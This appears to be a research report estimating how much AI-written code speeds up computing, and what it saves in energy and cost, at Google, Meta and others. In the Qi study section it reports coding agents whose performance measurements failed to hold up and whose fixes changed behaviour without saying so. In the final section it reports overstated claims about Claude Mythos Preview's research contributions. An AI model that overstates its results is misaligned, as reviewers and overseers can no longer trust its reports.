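### A faster kernel for Gemini

AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. The kernel splits large matrices into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip. Google collected the shapes that its kernel users worked with, had AlphaEvolve optimise a rule for choosing block sizes on half of them, and tested the rule on the other half. The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average with this rule than with the one Google's experts had designed, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent.

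The kernel's share of training time can be calculated from these two figures. A speedup of 1.23x removes 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7 per cent, of the kernel's running time. If that saving equals 1 per cent of training time, the kernel must have taken 0.01/0.187, or about 5 per cent, of the total. Because the 1 per cent figure is rounded, the true reduction could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent, which would put the kernel's share between 2.7 and 8 per cent. The compute multiplier is 1.01 for Gemini training and smaller for Google's computing as a whole.

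Novikov and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve made an attention kernel 32 per cent faster for a model that Google runs at large scale, and the code around it 15 per cent faster. They don't say that Google deployed either change.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed further uses. A change to Google's Spanner database cut the data written to storage for each request by 20 per cent, and ideas for the compiler reduced software's storage space by nearly 9 per cent. Among outside customers, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the scientific software company Schrödinger sped up its models of atomic forces about fourfold. None of these figures measures a gain across a whole fleet. Google Cloud repeats the original 0.7, 23 and 1 per cent when it promotes AlphaEvolve to businesses. The best fleet-wide evidence therefore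 describes what models from 2024 and early 2025 could do, and today's models are far more capable.

### ECO's thousands of small edits

Google's ECO makes simple repairs in thousands of places, whereas AlphaEvolve searches for one very good program at a time. Lin, Maas and colleagues (2025, updated 2026) first searched decades of Google's code changes for common inefficiencies. For example, a program may build a list one item at a time without reserving space for it, so the computer repeatedly has to move the list to a larger block of memory.

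ECO uses fleet-wide measurements to find functions that consume a lot of processor time, then searches them for code that resembles a known inefficiency. A Gemini model rewrites the function. If the new version passes automated tests and a review by the model, ECO sends it to the engineers who own the code, and they decide whether to accept it. After release, Google monitors the change's effect on processor use.

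The table gives the results for three types of inefficiency. Its percentages leave out a few changes that failed for other reasons or that Google later reversed.

| Inefficiency | Changes generated | Accepted and kept | Failed automated checks | Rejected by reviewers | Cores saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless copying of data | 4,959 | 46.5% | 16.1% | 35.8% | 331,000 |
| Repeated look-ups in a table | 1,421 | 15.4% | 37.4% | 46.6% | 125,000 |
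| Lists without reserved space | 4,035 | 56.9% | 20.1% | 22.9% | 618,000 |

Slightly less than half of the 10,415 changes reached production. Across all types of inefficiency, Google has accepted more than 6,400 changes from ECO and reversed fewer than 0.5 per cent of them.

Lin, Maas and colleagues put the total saving at "several hundred thousand normalized CPU cores", where a normalised core is the processing power of one core on a particular machine. The savings in the table add up to more than a million, possibly because they cover a different period. Converting either total into a compute multiplier requires the size of Google's fleet. Saving 500,000 cores would free 0.5 per cent of a fleet equivalent to 100 million such cores, or 2.5 per cent of one equivalent to 20 million.

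### Meta, Databricks and Together AI

Meta's agents write kernels for several makes and generations of chip, including proprietary ones. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speedups of 1.25x to 17x on production workloads, and correct results for all 480 combinations of operation and hardware platform. Development time fell from weeks to hours. Converting the speedups into a compute multiplier would require knowing each workload's share of total compute.

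More companies adopted such systems in 2026. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), published in September, describes agents that write and validate specialised kernels for running AI models. In November, Together AI, which sells access to AI models, launched the Together Compiler. Its agents test hundreds of candidate kernels in a single run, and an engineer must approve every change before it goes into service.

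In *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*, Cross (2026) reports that Together AI's own benchmarks show up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X chip. Tokens per GPU is a better measure than kernel speed because it covers everything the chip does to produce an answer. But Cross doesn't state the baseline or how much of the gain comes from AI-written code.

By Amdahl's law, faster kernels alone could raise output 3.7-fold only if they replaced code that took at least 73 per cent of the running time. Agarwal and colleagues found that, on Nvidia chips, operations outside the tuned libraries took only 9 to 17 per cent of the time when language models were in use. The baseline software therefore probably made poor use of the AMD chip, or other changes, such as lower precision or larger batches of requests, contributed to the gain. The 3.7-fold figure is also a maximum,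 so the average across Together AI's models is presumably lower.

### Merged, not measured

Outsiders can rerun changes to public projects, unlike code inside Google or Meta. Qi and colleagues did this in *Merged, Not Measured*, the September 2026 study in which only 18 of 30 accepted fixes met the standard for a real gain. They started with 71,677 changes that six coding agents, including GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Devin, had proposed to public projects by October 2025. A text filter cut these to 7,660, and language models cut those to 1,613. The researchers read the remaining changes and confirmed 1,262 performance fixes in 582 projects.

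The projects had accepted ("merged") 625 of the fixes and rejected 480, while 157 were still open. Only 15 per cent of the merged fixes and 20 per cent of the rejected ones came with a timing or other measurement, and 11 per cent of all the fixes included a performance test or benchmark. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3 per cent of the discussions of rejected fixes.

Qi and colleagues found that the share of earlier AI contributions a project had merged predicted whether it would accept an AI-written performance fix better than anything they measured about the fix itself. Projects that had merged at most 40 per cent of earlier contributions from agents accepted 33 per cent of the performance fixes, compared with 84 per cent for projects that had merged over 90 per cent. Many accepted fixes received little or no review. In 306 cases, the person who had used the agent also merged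 its fix, and 209 of these merges took less than an hour. The owner of one audio program took four minutes to merge a fix that was supposed to store frequency data for reuse. The new code never recorded which audio the data belonged to, so the program kept recalculating the data.

Qi and colleagues timed the 30 merged fixes at three workload sizes, running each version 12 times at each size. Eighteen fixes succeeded, three improved the program by less than promised, six produced no significant gain, and three made it slower. The median speedup was 1.8x. Ten fixes had come with a specific figure for the improvement, and only four reached it. Fourteen fixes also changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions left out. The fixes' own tests were little help, because they also passed on the old code in 17 of the 28 cases where they could run on it.

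The agents' measurements were also unreliable. Qi and colleagues reran 23 rejected fixes that came with a measurement, and six held up, four held up partly and 13 failed. The median speedup was 1.02x. These results can't be compared directly with those for merged fixes, because each version ran only three times and an AI agent constructed most of the workloads.

The researchers also selected only merged fixes that would run in isolation, which favours small changes whose gains easily disappear inside a larger program. The failure rate among all merged fixes may therefore be lower, and newer agents may do better.

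Even so, the number of merged optimisations is a poor measure of how many programs became faster. Counting all 30 as successes would overstate the true number by two-thirds. A low rate of reversals is also a poor measure, because a company has little reason to reverse a change that has no effect. ECO's 99.5 per cent therefore shows that its changes rarely do damage, and the evidence that they help comes from Google's measurements of processor use.

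### Why gains shrink in service

Users may run a program on much smaller or larger inputs than its testers did. One fix that Qi and colleagues reran replaced a simple search through a list with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the list. With 600 entries the new version was 4.8 times faster, but with the four entries in the project's own test it was 9 per cent slower. Eight of the 30 fixes were slower than the old code at one or more of the three input sizes. Google reduced this risk for the Gemini kernel by collecting real matrix shapes before the search for optimisations began.

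The speedup also depends on traffic. A kernel tuned for large batches of requests gains little during quiet hours, when the server has few to combine. A service's average speedup should therefore weight busy and quiet periods by the chip-hours they use.

The rest of the program can also cancel a gain. Copilot cut the loading time of one program component from about 170 milliseconds to 13 by postponing some of the work until the first command. The maintainer pointed out that every session runs that command, so users would still have to wait. In another project, Copilot added a cache for users' names and email addresses, but the maintainer rejected it because the project already had a cache that could be used instead. Either change could look like a large improvement in a test of the component alone.

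Review removes bad changes, but it takes time and sometimes removes good ones. A Google reviewer rejected a correct ECO change that reserved space for two items, although a later line of the program confirmed that there would be exactly two. Another reviewer replaced a correct ECO change with one that increased processor use so much that Google had to reverse it. Faults can also appear after review. The binary search, for example, failed to find some entries when users had added them in descending order, and the project had to fix it.

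Companies may prefer optimisations that their engineers can understand. Google DeepMind chose AlphaEvolve's short scheduling formula over a method based on deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. The formula performed better, and engineers could read it, predict its behaviour and correct it if something went wrong.

A kernel written for one model on one chip stops saving computing time when the company replaces either. Suppose a model stays in service for 26 weeks and a better kernel would save 2 per cent of its computing time. A kernel that engineers take six weeks to write would save about 1.5 per cent over the model's lifetime, while one that agents write overnight would save nearly the full 2 per cent. Together AI aims to deliver higher throughput within 24 hours of a new open model's release, and says that users of OpenRouter, a marketplace for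 AI models, strongly favour recent models.

General rules last longer than kernels tuned to a single case. AlphaEvolve's rule for block sizes works for matrix shapes it was never tuned on, whereas engineers who search for the best settings must repeat the search whenever the shape changes. AlphaEvolve found the rule in days. Doing the work by hand would have taken several months according to Novikov and colleagues, but weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement.

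### Why gains can grow

A tiny improvement can be valuable if it runs on enough machines. ECO's 6,400 accepted changes altered about 25,000 lines of code, an average of about four lines each. If they save 500,000 cores in total, the average change frees nearly 80 cores for as long as the program stays in use.

AI can also optimise code that no expert would have had time for. Lin, Maas and colleagues cite a study of Google's data centres that found much of processor time goes to programs too small to justify manual optimisation. They estimate model fees of $3,000 for 10,000 ECO changes at 2026 prices, or 30 cents each, so even a small saving can be worthwhile.

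AI can be useful in production without matching an expert. Lin, Maas and colleagues had ECO's original model, Gemini Pro 1.0, optimise three small test programs in four ways, with five attempts each. A human expert made the programs 3.59, 1.22 and 1.82 times faster. The model's median speedup never exceeded 1.22x, and on the first program it was about 1.0x. The model would have scored poorly on a benchmark that used expert patches as its baseline. Yet ECO, which later switched to newer models, saved hundreds of thousands of cores because it could work on far more code than the experts could.

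This source of gains can run out. As ECO repairs the simple inefficiencies, the remaining ones require larger changes, and more of the places it identifies are unsuitable.

Proprietary chips also offer more room for improvement than popular GPUs, because fewer experts have optimised software for them. KernelEvolve's agents write kernels for such chips, but depend on Meta for information about the hardware because it was absent from the models' training data. Other optimisation problems are too large for people to explore by hand. *AI-PROPELLER* (Ananda, Gupta and Grossman, 2026) uses AlphaEvolve to arrange the machine code of very large programs, which has far too many possible layouts to test them all.

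### What companies would need to compare

A company that measures its computers before and after an optimisation may mistake other changes for the effect of the new code. If it replaces 5 per cent of its machines with new ones that are 1.3 times as fast, its total capacity rises by 1.5 per cent, twice the gain from AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule. Traffic also varies by hour and season, and other engineers release their own improvements in the meantime.

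The remedy is to run the old and new versions at the same time on similar groups of machines, preferably chosen at random. *How Google Does It* (Vaish and Chen, 2026) explains that Google tests changes to basic software, such as memory allocators, this way. The simulator allowed a similar comparison for the scheduling rule, because it could apply the old and new rules to the same jobs. The later measurements are harder to interpret because, once the new rule ran on the entire fleet, no machines were left running the old rule for comparison, unless Google had kept some back during the roll-out.

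The most useful comparison for Together AI's 3.7x gain would be between the new service and the same service with the old kernels put back. The difference in output would show how much the AI-written code contributes, and the rest of the gain would come from other changes to the service.

None of these comparisons shows what engineers would have achieved without AI. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in Google's AI chips, but Google's other design tools independently found the same improvement, so the chip would have had it anyway. In one of the public projects that Qi and colleagues studied, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated data. Nobody approved the proposal, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and the project accepted the change within minutes.

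ECO's gains are less likely to have happened without it. Clang-Tidy, a rule-based checker that Google already used, could repair only one of six variants of the missing-space problem, while ECO could repair all six. Engineers might have fixed some of the other five by hand, but the saving often would not have justified their time.

How much AlphaEvolve contributed through the Gemini kernel depends on how long Google's engineers would have needed to find an equally good rule. If they would have found it six months later, AlphaEvolve's contribution is six months of 1 per cent savings, plus whatever the engineers accomplished in the time it saved them.

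## Energy use and cost per unit of output

If an optimisation lets a company's servers produce 20 per cent more answers, the energy and cost per answer fall by less than 20 per cent. Chips usually draw more power when they work faster, and the company still pays for its hardware and staff. Finding the optimisation also takes money and energy, which can outweigh the savings if the program runs on only a few machines.

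### Energy per unit of output

The energy a service uses for each unit of output, such as an answer or a million tokens, is

energy per unit = PUE × (power in use × time in use + idle power × idle time) / output

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy a data centre consumes divided by the energy that reaches its computers. It accounts for cooling and losses in power conversion.

A 2x speedup halves a job's running time, but it halves the energy only if the average power stays the same. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu et al., 2026) divides a chip's power into static power, which it draws all the time, and dynamic power, which depends on how much it computes and how much data it moves. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds on a chip with a static power of 150 watts. The static part uses 15,000 joules (a joule is one watt for one second), and computing and moving data use another 25,000.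 The total is 40,000 joules, and the average power is 400 watts. A program that does the same operations in 50 seconds halves the static part to 7,500 joules but still needs the other 25,000. The total falls to 32,500 joules, a saving of about 19 per cent, and the average power rises to 650 watts. To halve the total energy, the program would also have to halve the dynamic part, for example by moving less data.

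Two equally fast programs can use different amounts of energy. In an experiment in *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026), an AI agent wrote kernels for Swish, a simple operation on each number in a list. One run rewarded only speed, and the other added a small reward for saving energy. The two resulting kernels were both 2.52 times as fast as PyTorch and moved the same amount of data, but the second used 11.6 per cent less dynamic energy. It had 56 instructions instead of 216, largely because it used a quicker, less exact form of division. The first kernel's extra instructions took no extra time, because the chip was already waiting for memory, but they still used energy. This result covers a single operation, and most energy savings in the experiments came with a gain in speed, so a search for speed alone would have found them too.

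Saving energy can make a program faster if the chip is at its power limit, which is about 1,000 watts for Nvidia's B200. A kernel that would exceed this limit forces the chip to lower its clock speed, so the running time is roughly the energy the kernel uses divided by the power limit. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, designed a matrix multiplication kernel that took 0.6 per cent more clock cycles than the best version in Nvidia's cuBLAS library but used 5.6 per cent less energy, because it moved less data. The chip could then run at a higher clock speed, and the kernel was 5.19 per cent faster. A benchmark that fixes the clock speed, as SOL-ExecBench does, would have ranked it slightly behind cuBLAS.

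Power limits matter most in training and prefill, which consist largely of big matrix multiplications. During text generation, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory and draws far less than its maximum power. Many published estimates of energy use ignore this and multiply the running time by the chip's rated power. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* that such estimates overstated measured energy use by up to 4.1x. The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display is not a reliable substitute for measuring power, because it is the share of time in which the chip was running any kernel, even a stalled one (*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*).

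### Energy per Gemini prompt

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete public account of energy use in a working AI service. It is based on measurements of the power that machines drew while serving Google's Gemini assistant. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. The AI chips used 0.14 of this, the host machines' processors and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02. A kernel that cut the chips' energy by 10 per cent would cut the total by only about 6 per cent, if nothing else changed.

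The result depends heavily on what the calculation includes. If it counts only the AI chips, and only in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt, the figure falls from 0.24 to 0.10 watt-hours. Neither figure includes the energy used to train the models.

A year earlier, the median prompt had used 33 times as much energy, or about 8 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to fuller use of the machines. They don't give separate figures for the many contributing changes, which include mixture-of-experts models, lower precision, small models trained to imitate larger ones, and better compilers and kernels. They give no figure for AI-written code either, but its effect was probably small, since AlphaEvolve's gains across Google's fleet and in Gemini training were no more than about 1 per cent. Even if AI-written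 code had made serving 5 per cent more efficient, the improvement without it would have been a factor of 31.

The 33x figure is also for the median prompt, whose energy use can change much more than the total. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by it, and reports the figure for the model that serves the middle prompt. Suppose a large model uses 5 watt-hours per prompt and a small one uses 0.2. If the large model's share of prompts falls from 60 to 40 per cent, the median falls from 5 watt-hours to 0.2, a 25-fold drop, while the average falls only from 3.1 watt-hours to 2.1. Google prefers the median because a few very demanding prompts can distort an average, but the average is the better guide to how much computing power Google has saved.

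### Batching, hardware, precision and code

Controlled measurements can separate causes that Google's account combines. Chung and colleagues ran 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 GPUs. The table gives some of their results for language models, then covers the kernel from *Joule is FLOP*.

| Change | Effect on energy for the same work |
|---|---|
| Processing more requests at once (larger batches) | Up to 3–5x less |
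| Mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters active, instead of an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model | 3.56x less |
| B200 instead of H100, at the same response time | 35% less (median) |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, batches of 65–256 | 11% less (median) |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, batches of 8–16 | 30% more (median) |
| Matrix multiplication kernel that moves less data, instead of the best in cuBLAS | 5.6% less |

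The kernel has the smallest effect, but it is the only change measured against a baseline that specialists had already optimised for years. A service still running plain PyTorch code could save much more from better kernels.

The effects can't simply be multiplied together, because some depend on others. Converting numbers to 8 bits takes extra operations, so it helps only when the batch is large enough to keep the chip busy. Batch size depends on memory. One H100 running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B could process only 64 requests at a time, because the model took up most of the memory. Two H100s could process 2,048 and used 68 per cent less energy per token. An optimisation that frees memory could therefore save more energy than one that speeds up the arithmetic, even if it performs worse in a kernel benchmark.

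### Cost per million tokens

The cost of a unit of output is

cost per unit = (hardware depreciation + electricity + staff and other operating costs) / output

Suppose a GPU and its share of a server cost $42,000 and last four years, which comes to about $1.20 an hour. Together they draw 1 kilowatt, including cooling, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff and other operating costs come to 50 cents an hour. The GPU produces 1,000 tokens a second until new code raises this by 20 per cent and the power draw by 10 per cent. (All these figures are illustrative.)

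| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, per hour | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Electricity, per hour | $0.10 | $0.11 |
| Staff and other costs, per hour | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total cost per hour | $1.80 | $1.81 |
| Tokens per hour | 3.60 million | 4.32 million |
| **Cost per million tokens** | **$0.500** | **$0.419** |
| **Energy per million tokens** | **0.278 kWh** | **0.255 kWh** |

The cost per token falls by 16 per cent and the energy per token by 8 per cent. Nearly all the money saved comes from spreading the cost of hardware and staff over more tokens. Electricity was less than 6 per cent of the total cost to begin with. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* converts energy into dollars by multiplying it by the local electricity price, so its dollar figure covers only a small part of the cost of serving a model.

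The company gets this saving only if it has a use for the extra capacity. If customers want no more tokens than before, the GPU sits idle a sixth of the time and still loses value. If it draws 300 watts when idle, the cost would fall only from 50 to 49.9 cents per million tokens. To save more, the company would have to give the GPU other work, rent it out or buy fewer GPUs next time.

The comparison also has to hold quality and response time constant, because a company can cut its costs by making users wait. In Chung and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, allowing Llama 3.1 8B up to a tenth of a second per token could use 44 per cent less energy than the fastest configuration. Most people can't read faster than that, so the slower setting would suit a chatbot, but it is not an improvement in the code. Tokens are also an imperfect unit of output. Mistral Large's responses in the same benchmark were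 36 per cent longer than those of Mixtral 8×7B, so at an equal cost per token, each response would have cost 36 per cent more.

### Paying for the search

An optimisation is worth finding if it saves more than it costs:

net saving = computing cost avoided over the code's useful life − (search + testing + review)

A program that runs s times faster saves a fraction 1 − 1/s of its old computing cost. The company therefore breaks even once running the old code would have cost (search + testing + review) / (1 − 1/s).

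In its 2025 KernelBench study, METR calculated that an optimisation by OpenAI's o3-mini paid for itself after an average of 27 hours of use on an H100. At the model's average speedup of 1.81x, a 27-hour job takes 15 hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, the 12 hours saved are worth $30, which is close to METR's search costs.

Three things would lengthen the break-even time for most companies. If the code were already well tuned and an agent could speed it up by only 2 per cent, recovering the same $30 would take about 600 hours. METR's figure includes AI model fees and the GPU time for testing kernels, but no human review. If an engineer spent two hours checking the new kernel at $150 an hour, the break-even time would rise from 27 hours to about 300. Development would also add to the cost, since METR spent about four engineer-weeks on the whole project, including building the agent.

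Human kernel engineers often earn thousands of dollars per kernel, according to METR. An equally fast kernel that cost $3,000 would need about 2,700 hours of use to recover that cost. METR concluded that AI-written kernels could help projects with computing budgets of only hundreds of dollars, too small to justify hiring a specialist.

For large companies, the size of the fleet matters far more than the cost of the search. Ten thousand GPUs use 27 GPU-hours in ten seconds. The next table assumes that an optimisation costs $10,000 to find, test and review, and saves 1 per cent of a fleet's computing time. It also assumes that each GPU costs $2.50 an hour and runs constantly.

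| GPUs running the program | Net saving if the code lasts six weeks | Net saving if the code lasts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −$9,750 | −$7,800 |
| 100 | −$7,500 | $11,900 |
| 1,000 | $15,200 | $209,000 |
| 10,000 | $242,000 | $2.18 million |

A 1 per cent gain on 20 GPUs is worth about $4,400 over a year of use. That would justify the $2,500 METR estimated for human work on the NanoGPT speedrun, but not a $10,000 agent run. On 10,000 GPUs, the same gain would cover either cost within two days. METR estimated that leading laboratories spend about five engineer-years optimising inference for each new model design. At $150 an hour, that is around $1.5 million, which a 0.7 per cent gain on 10,000 GPUs would recover in a year.

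The resources used for search vary widely across published studies. The full evaluation in *KernelOPT* (2026), a study of AI-written kernels, used about 1,100 H200 GPU-hours and 115 million tokens. If the resulting kernels cut running time by 10 per cent, they would have to run work that took 11,000 GPU-hours with the old kernels to save as much GPU time as the evaluation used, not counting the tokens.

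The break-even point for energy is the energy spent on the search divided by the energy saved each time the program runs. In *Green Code or Costly Code?*, Emami, Weigell and colleagues (2026) had 11 models with downloadable weights write and repeatedly revise solutions to 1,000 programming puzzles. They tried each model with four settings. In 42 of the 44 set-ups, the final programs used 4 to 886 per cent more energy than highly rated human solutions, so the search energy could never be recovered. The other two would need about 3.4 million and 64 million runs to break even.

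These results are a poor guide to what a leading laboratory could achieve, since the largest model had 35 billion parameters. The models also wrote their own programs instead of improving the human ones, whereas a company would have kept the human programs wherever they were better. The results are very different with an easier baseline. Emami and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared optimised programs with the same model's first attempts. One very inefficient program's energy use fell from 318 joules per run to 2.6, and the savings offset the energy used in the search within 100 runs, while another case needed 220,324 runs.

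### Falling prices

AI companies rarely publish what it costs to serve a model, so researchers study prices instead. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) calculates what customers would have paid to run three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

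To estimate how much of this came from better technology, they looked only at models with downloadable weights. Any company can serve these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about 3x a year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress in a broad sense, including smaller models, better training data, lower precision, larger batches and faster code, whether written by humans or AI.

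Nobody has published a separate estimate of the gains from AI-written code. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) uses a single technology term for everything from lower precision to new model designs. The other causes can be large. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the arithmetic per token 18-fold. If AI-written code had contributed a 5 per cent gain each year, the annual improvement without it would have been 2.86x instead of 3x, a difference too small to detect in price data.

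Earlier work by Epoch AI, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, found that the price per token at a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Part of the difference is that newer models often generate many more tokens to solve the same problem, so the price per token can fall much faster than the price per solved problem.

A price also includes the seller's profit margin, which can be negative. If the company in the example above charges $1 per million tokens, it can keep that price after better code cuts its cost from 50 cents to 42, and price data will not reflect the improvement. It can also leave its code unchanged and halve its price to win customers. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching a score of 40 to 60 per cent dropped suddenly for closed models but not for downloadable ones. Gundlach and colleagues suspect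 that competition caused the drop.

The price of reaching a given GPQA-Diamond score fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Faster kernels would presumably have made models in both ranges cheaper to serve, so most of the 31-fold drop probably has another cause, such as smaller models catching up with larger ones.

### Why total energy use can still rise

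Total energy use is the energy per unit multiplied by the number of units, so it falls only if efficiency improves faster than output grows. In the cost example, energy per token fell by 8 per cent, and processing 9 per cent more tokens would cancel the saving. If the company passed its full 16 per cent cost reduction on to customers, total energy use would rise as long as each 1 per cent cut in price increased demand by more than about 0.5 per cent. Economists call this increase in demand the rebound effect.

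Some of the extra demand comes from using more computation for each answer. Chung and colleagues found that answering difficult problems with step-by-step reasoning used an average of 4,625 joules per response, 25 times the 184 joules used for ordinary conversation. Gundlach and colleagues report that the price of running the most capable models on benchmarks has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the models are larger and generate more text. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, but notes that this does not imply lower total energy use. Google's total electricity use grew from 2023 to 2024, although efficiency improved.

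Many data centres can't get more electricity quickly, because new power plants and grid connections take years to build. Their operators therefore have a strong reason to use any energy they save to produce more output. If the energy per token falls by 20 per cent, a data centre limited to 100 megawatts can produce 25 per cent more tokens while still using 100 megawatts.

A power limit also changes the compute multiplier. In the example of the job that became twice as fast, each chip's power draw rose from 400 to 650 watts. If the data centre was already using all its available power, it could run only 62 per cent of its chips after the change, and its output would rise by 1.23x instead of 2x. An operator that had reserved enough power to run every chip at 650 watts would get the full 2x. A kernel that saved energy without running faster would have a compute multiplier of 1 for that operator,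 but more than 1 for the power-limited data centre, which could use the saved power to run more chips.

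## Estimates from the overall pace of AI progress

Researchers estimate the growth of effective compute by measuring how fast models improve, subtracting the part explained by growth in physical compute, and calling the remainder software progress. Gundlach and colleagues used a similar method to estimate the effect of better technology on AI prices. To find out how much AI contributed, researchers must then divide the software progress between AI systems and the people who use them.

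Suppose a laboratory's models improve so much in a year that matching them with the old software would take 30 times the previous year's training compute. If training compute tripled over the year, software accounts for the remaining factor of 10. That factor includes new model designs, better data and any training aimed at the benchmarks.

Estimates based on the overall pace of AI progress usually count training compute in arithmetic operations, so the software progress they measure mostly leaves out faster kernels. A kernel that gets more operations out of the same chips counts as growth in physical compute. Faster code raises measured software progress only indirectly, for example by letting researchers run more experiments.

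### How fast software improves

Epoch AI collected estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls. They come from Scher (2025), from two papers by Ho and colleagues, and from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, who needed such a figure for their forecast of slower compute growth. All the estimates mainly cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text.

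| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3x | 2x–40x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6x | 2x–50x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10x | 2x–400x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simple regression | 20x | 7x–40x |
| Scher, 2025, overall guess | 20x | 2x–200x |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including later training | 10x | 2x–50x |

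The ranges are wide because there is little data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach the top of any benchmark, which makes it hard to compare models over long periods. Some methods fit a trend to the models that used the least training compute at each level of ability, so two models can produce an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a 240-million-fold improvement in compute efficiency over a year.

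Statistical models avoid such extremes, but they depend on doubtful assumptions. One assumption is that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

Even a correct total could mislead readers about where the progress came from. At 10x a year, software would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models' designs are fairly similar. Much of this gain may come from better data, as Epoch AI suspects, because companies now filter and rewrite their training text. Some may come from training small models on the output of larger ones, as in the DistilBERT example, because the estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger models.

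Larger training runs may explain another part, because some innovations help more at larger scale. There are few controlled comparisons that could settle this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which measured the growing advantage of the Transformer, put progress at 2.23x a year for models trained with 10^23 operations. Its experiments stopped at 10^18, so that figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. If the result holds, much of the progress that seems to come from a series of new ideas came from training ever larger models with two old ones, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data.

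### A single gain and a faster rate

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) puts recent growth in effective compute at about 10x a year, with hardware and software contributing equally. That makes software progress about 3.2x a year, well below Epoch AI's best guess. The 10x total is useful for showing why a compute multiplier is very different from a faster rate of progress.

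| | No change | One-off multiplier of 2 | Rate of progress doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After one year | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| After two years | 100 | 200 | 10,000 |
| After three years | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |

"Twice as fast" here means doubling the exponent, so growth of 10x a year becomes 100x a year. A one-off multiplier of 2 puts the laboratory a constant 3.6 months ahead of its old schedule. In general, a multiplier of m saves log₁₀(m) years. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time saved about a day and a half, and its scheduling rule saved about a day. To double the rate from such gains alone, a laboratory would have to find about 231 more improvements of 1 per cent every year, on top of those it already finds. Gains in utilisation are also limited, since going from 20 to 100 per cent, which nobody can do in practice, would save about eight months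 and could happen only once.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) counts progress as three times faster if effective compute grows by as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. A single jump could meet that test only if it were enormous.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined with data from 2023 onwards. The best fit used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and another for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast, so the data showed both a jump and a faster trend. AI agents probably contributed little to the start of this acceleration, because the first reasoning models date from 2024, when agents could do much less research. An acceleration alone is therefore not evidence that AI is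 speeding up AI research.

### The bend in Anthropic's trend

Anthropic faced this attribution problem in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into one index. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model by finding the values that best fit the scores of about 300 models. Anthropic then plotted the abilities of its own best models over time, fitted one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier.

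The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models was taken as the bend in the trend. Such a wide range is unsurprising, since only a few models had set new highs and Mythos Preview alone accounted for much of the change. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, and Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest source of uncertainty.

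Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but denied that AI had doubled the pace. The people behind the advances it could identify said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Those models were also weaker than Mythos Preview, whose own contribution could show up only in later models. In the first weeks of internal use, there were claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, but when Anthropic looked into them, the contributions proved smaller than claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified.

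The interviews are the most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic keeps the advances secret. The slope also measures total progress, including gains from more compute, so an unusually large training run would steepen it too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) raises this possibility for Mythos Preview and points out that the model was a single data point.

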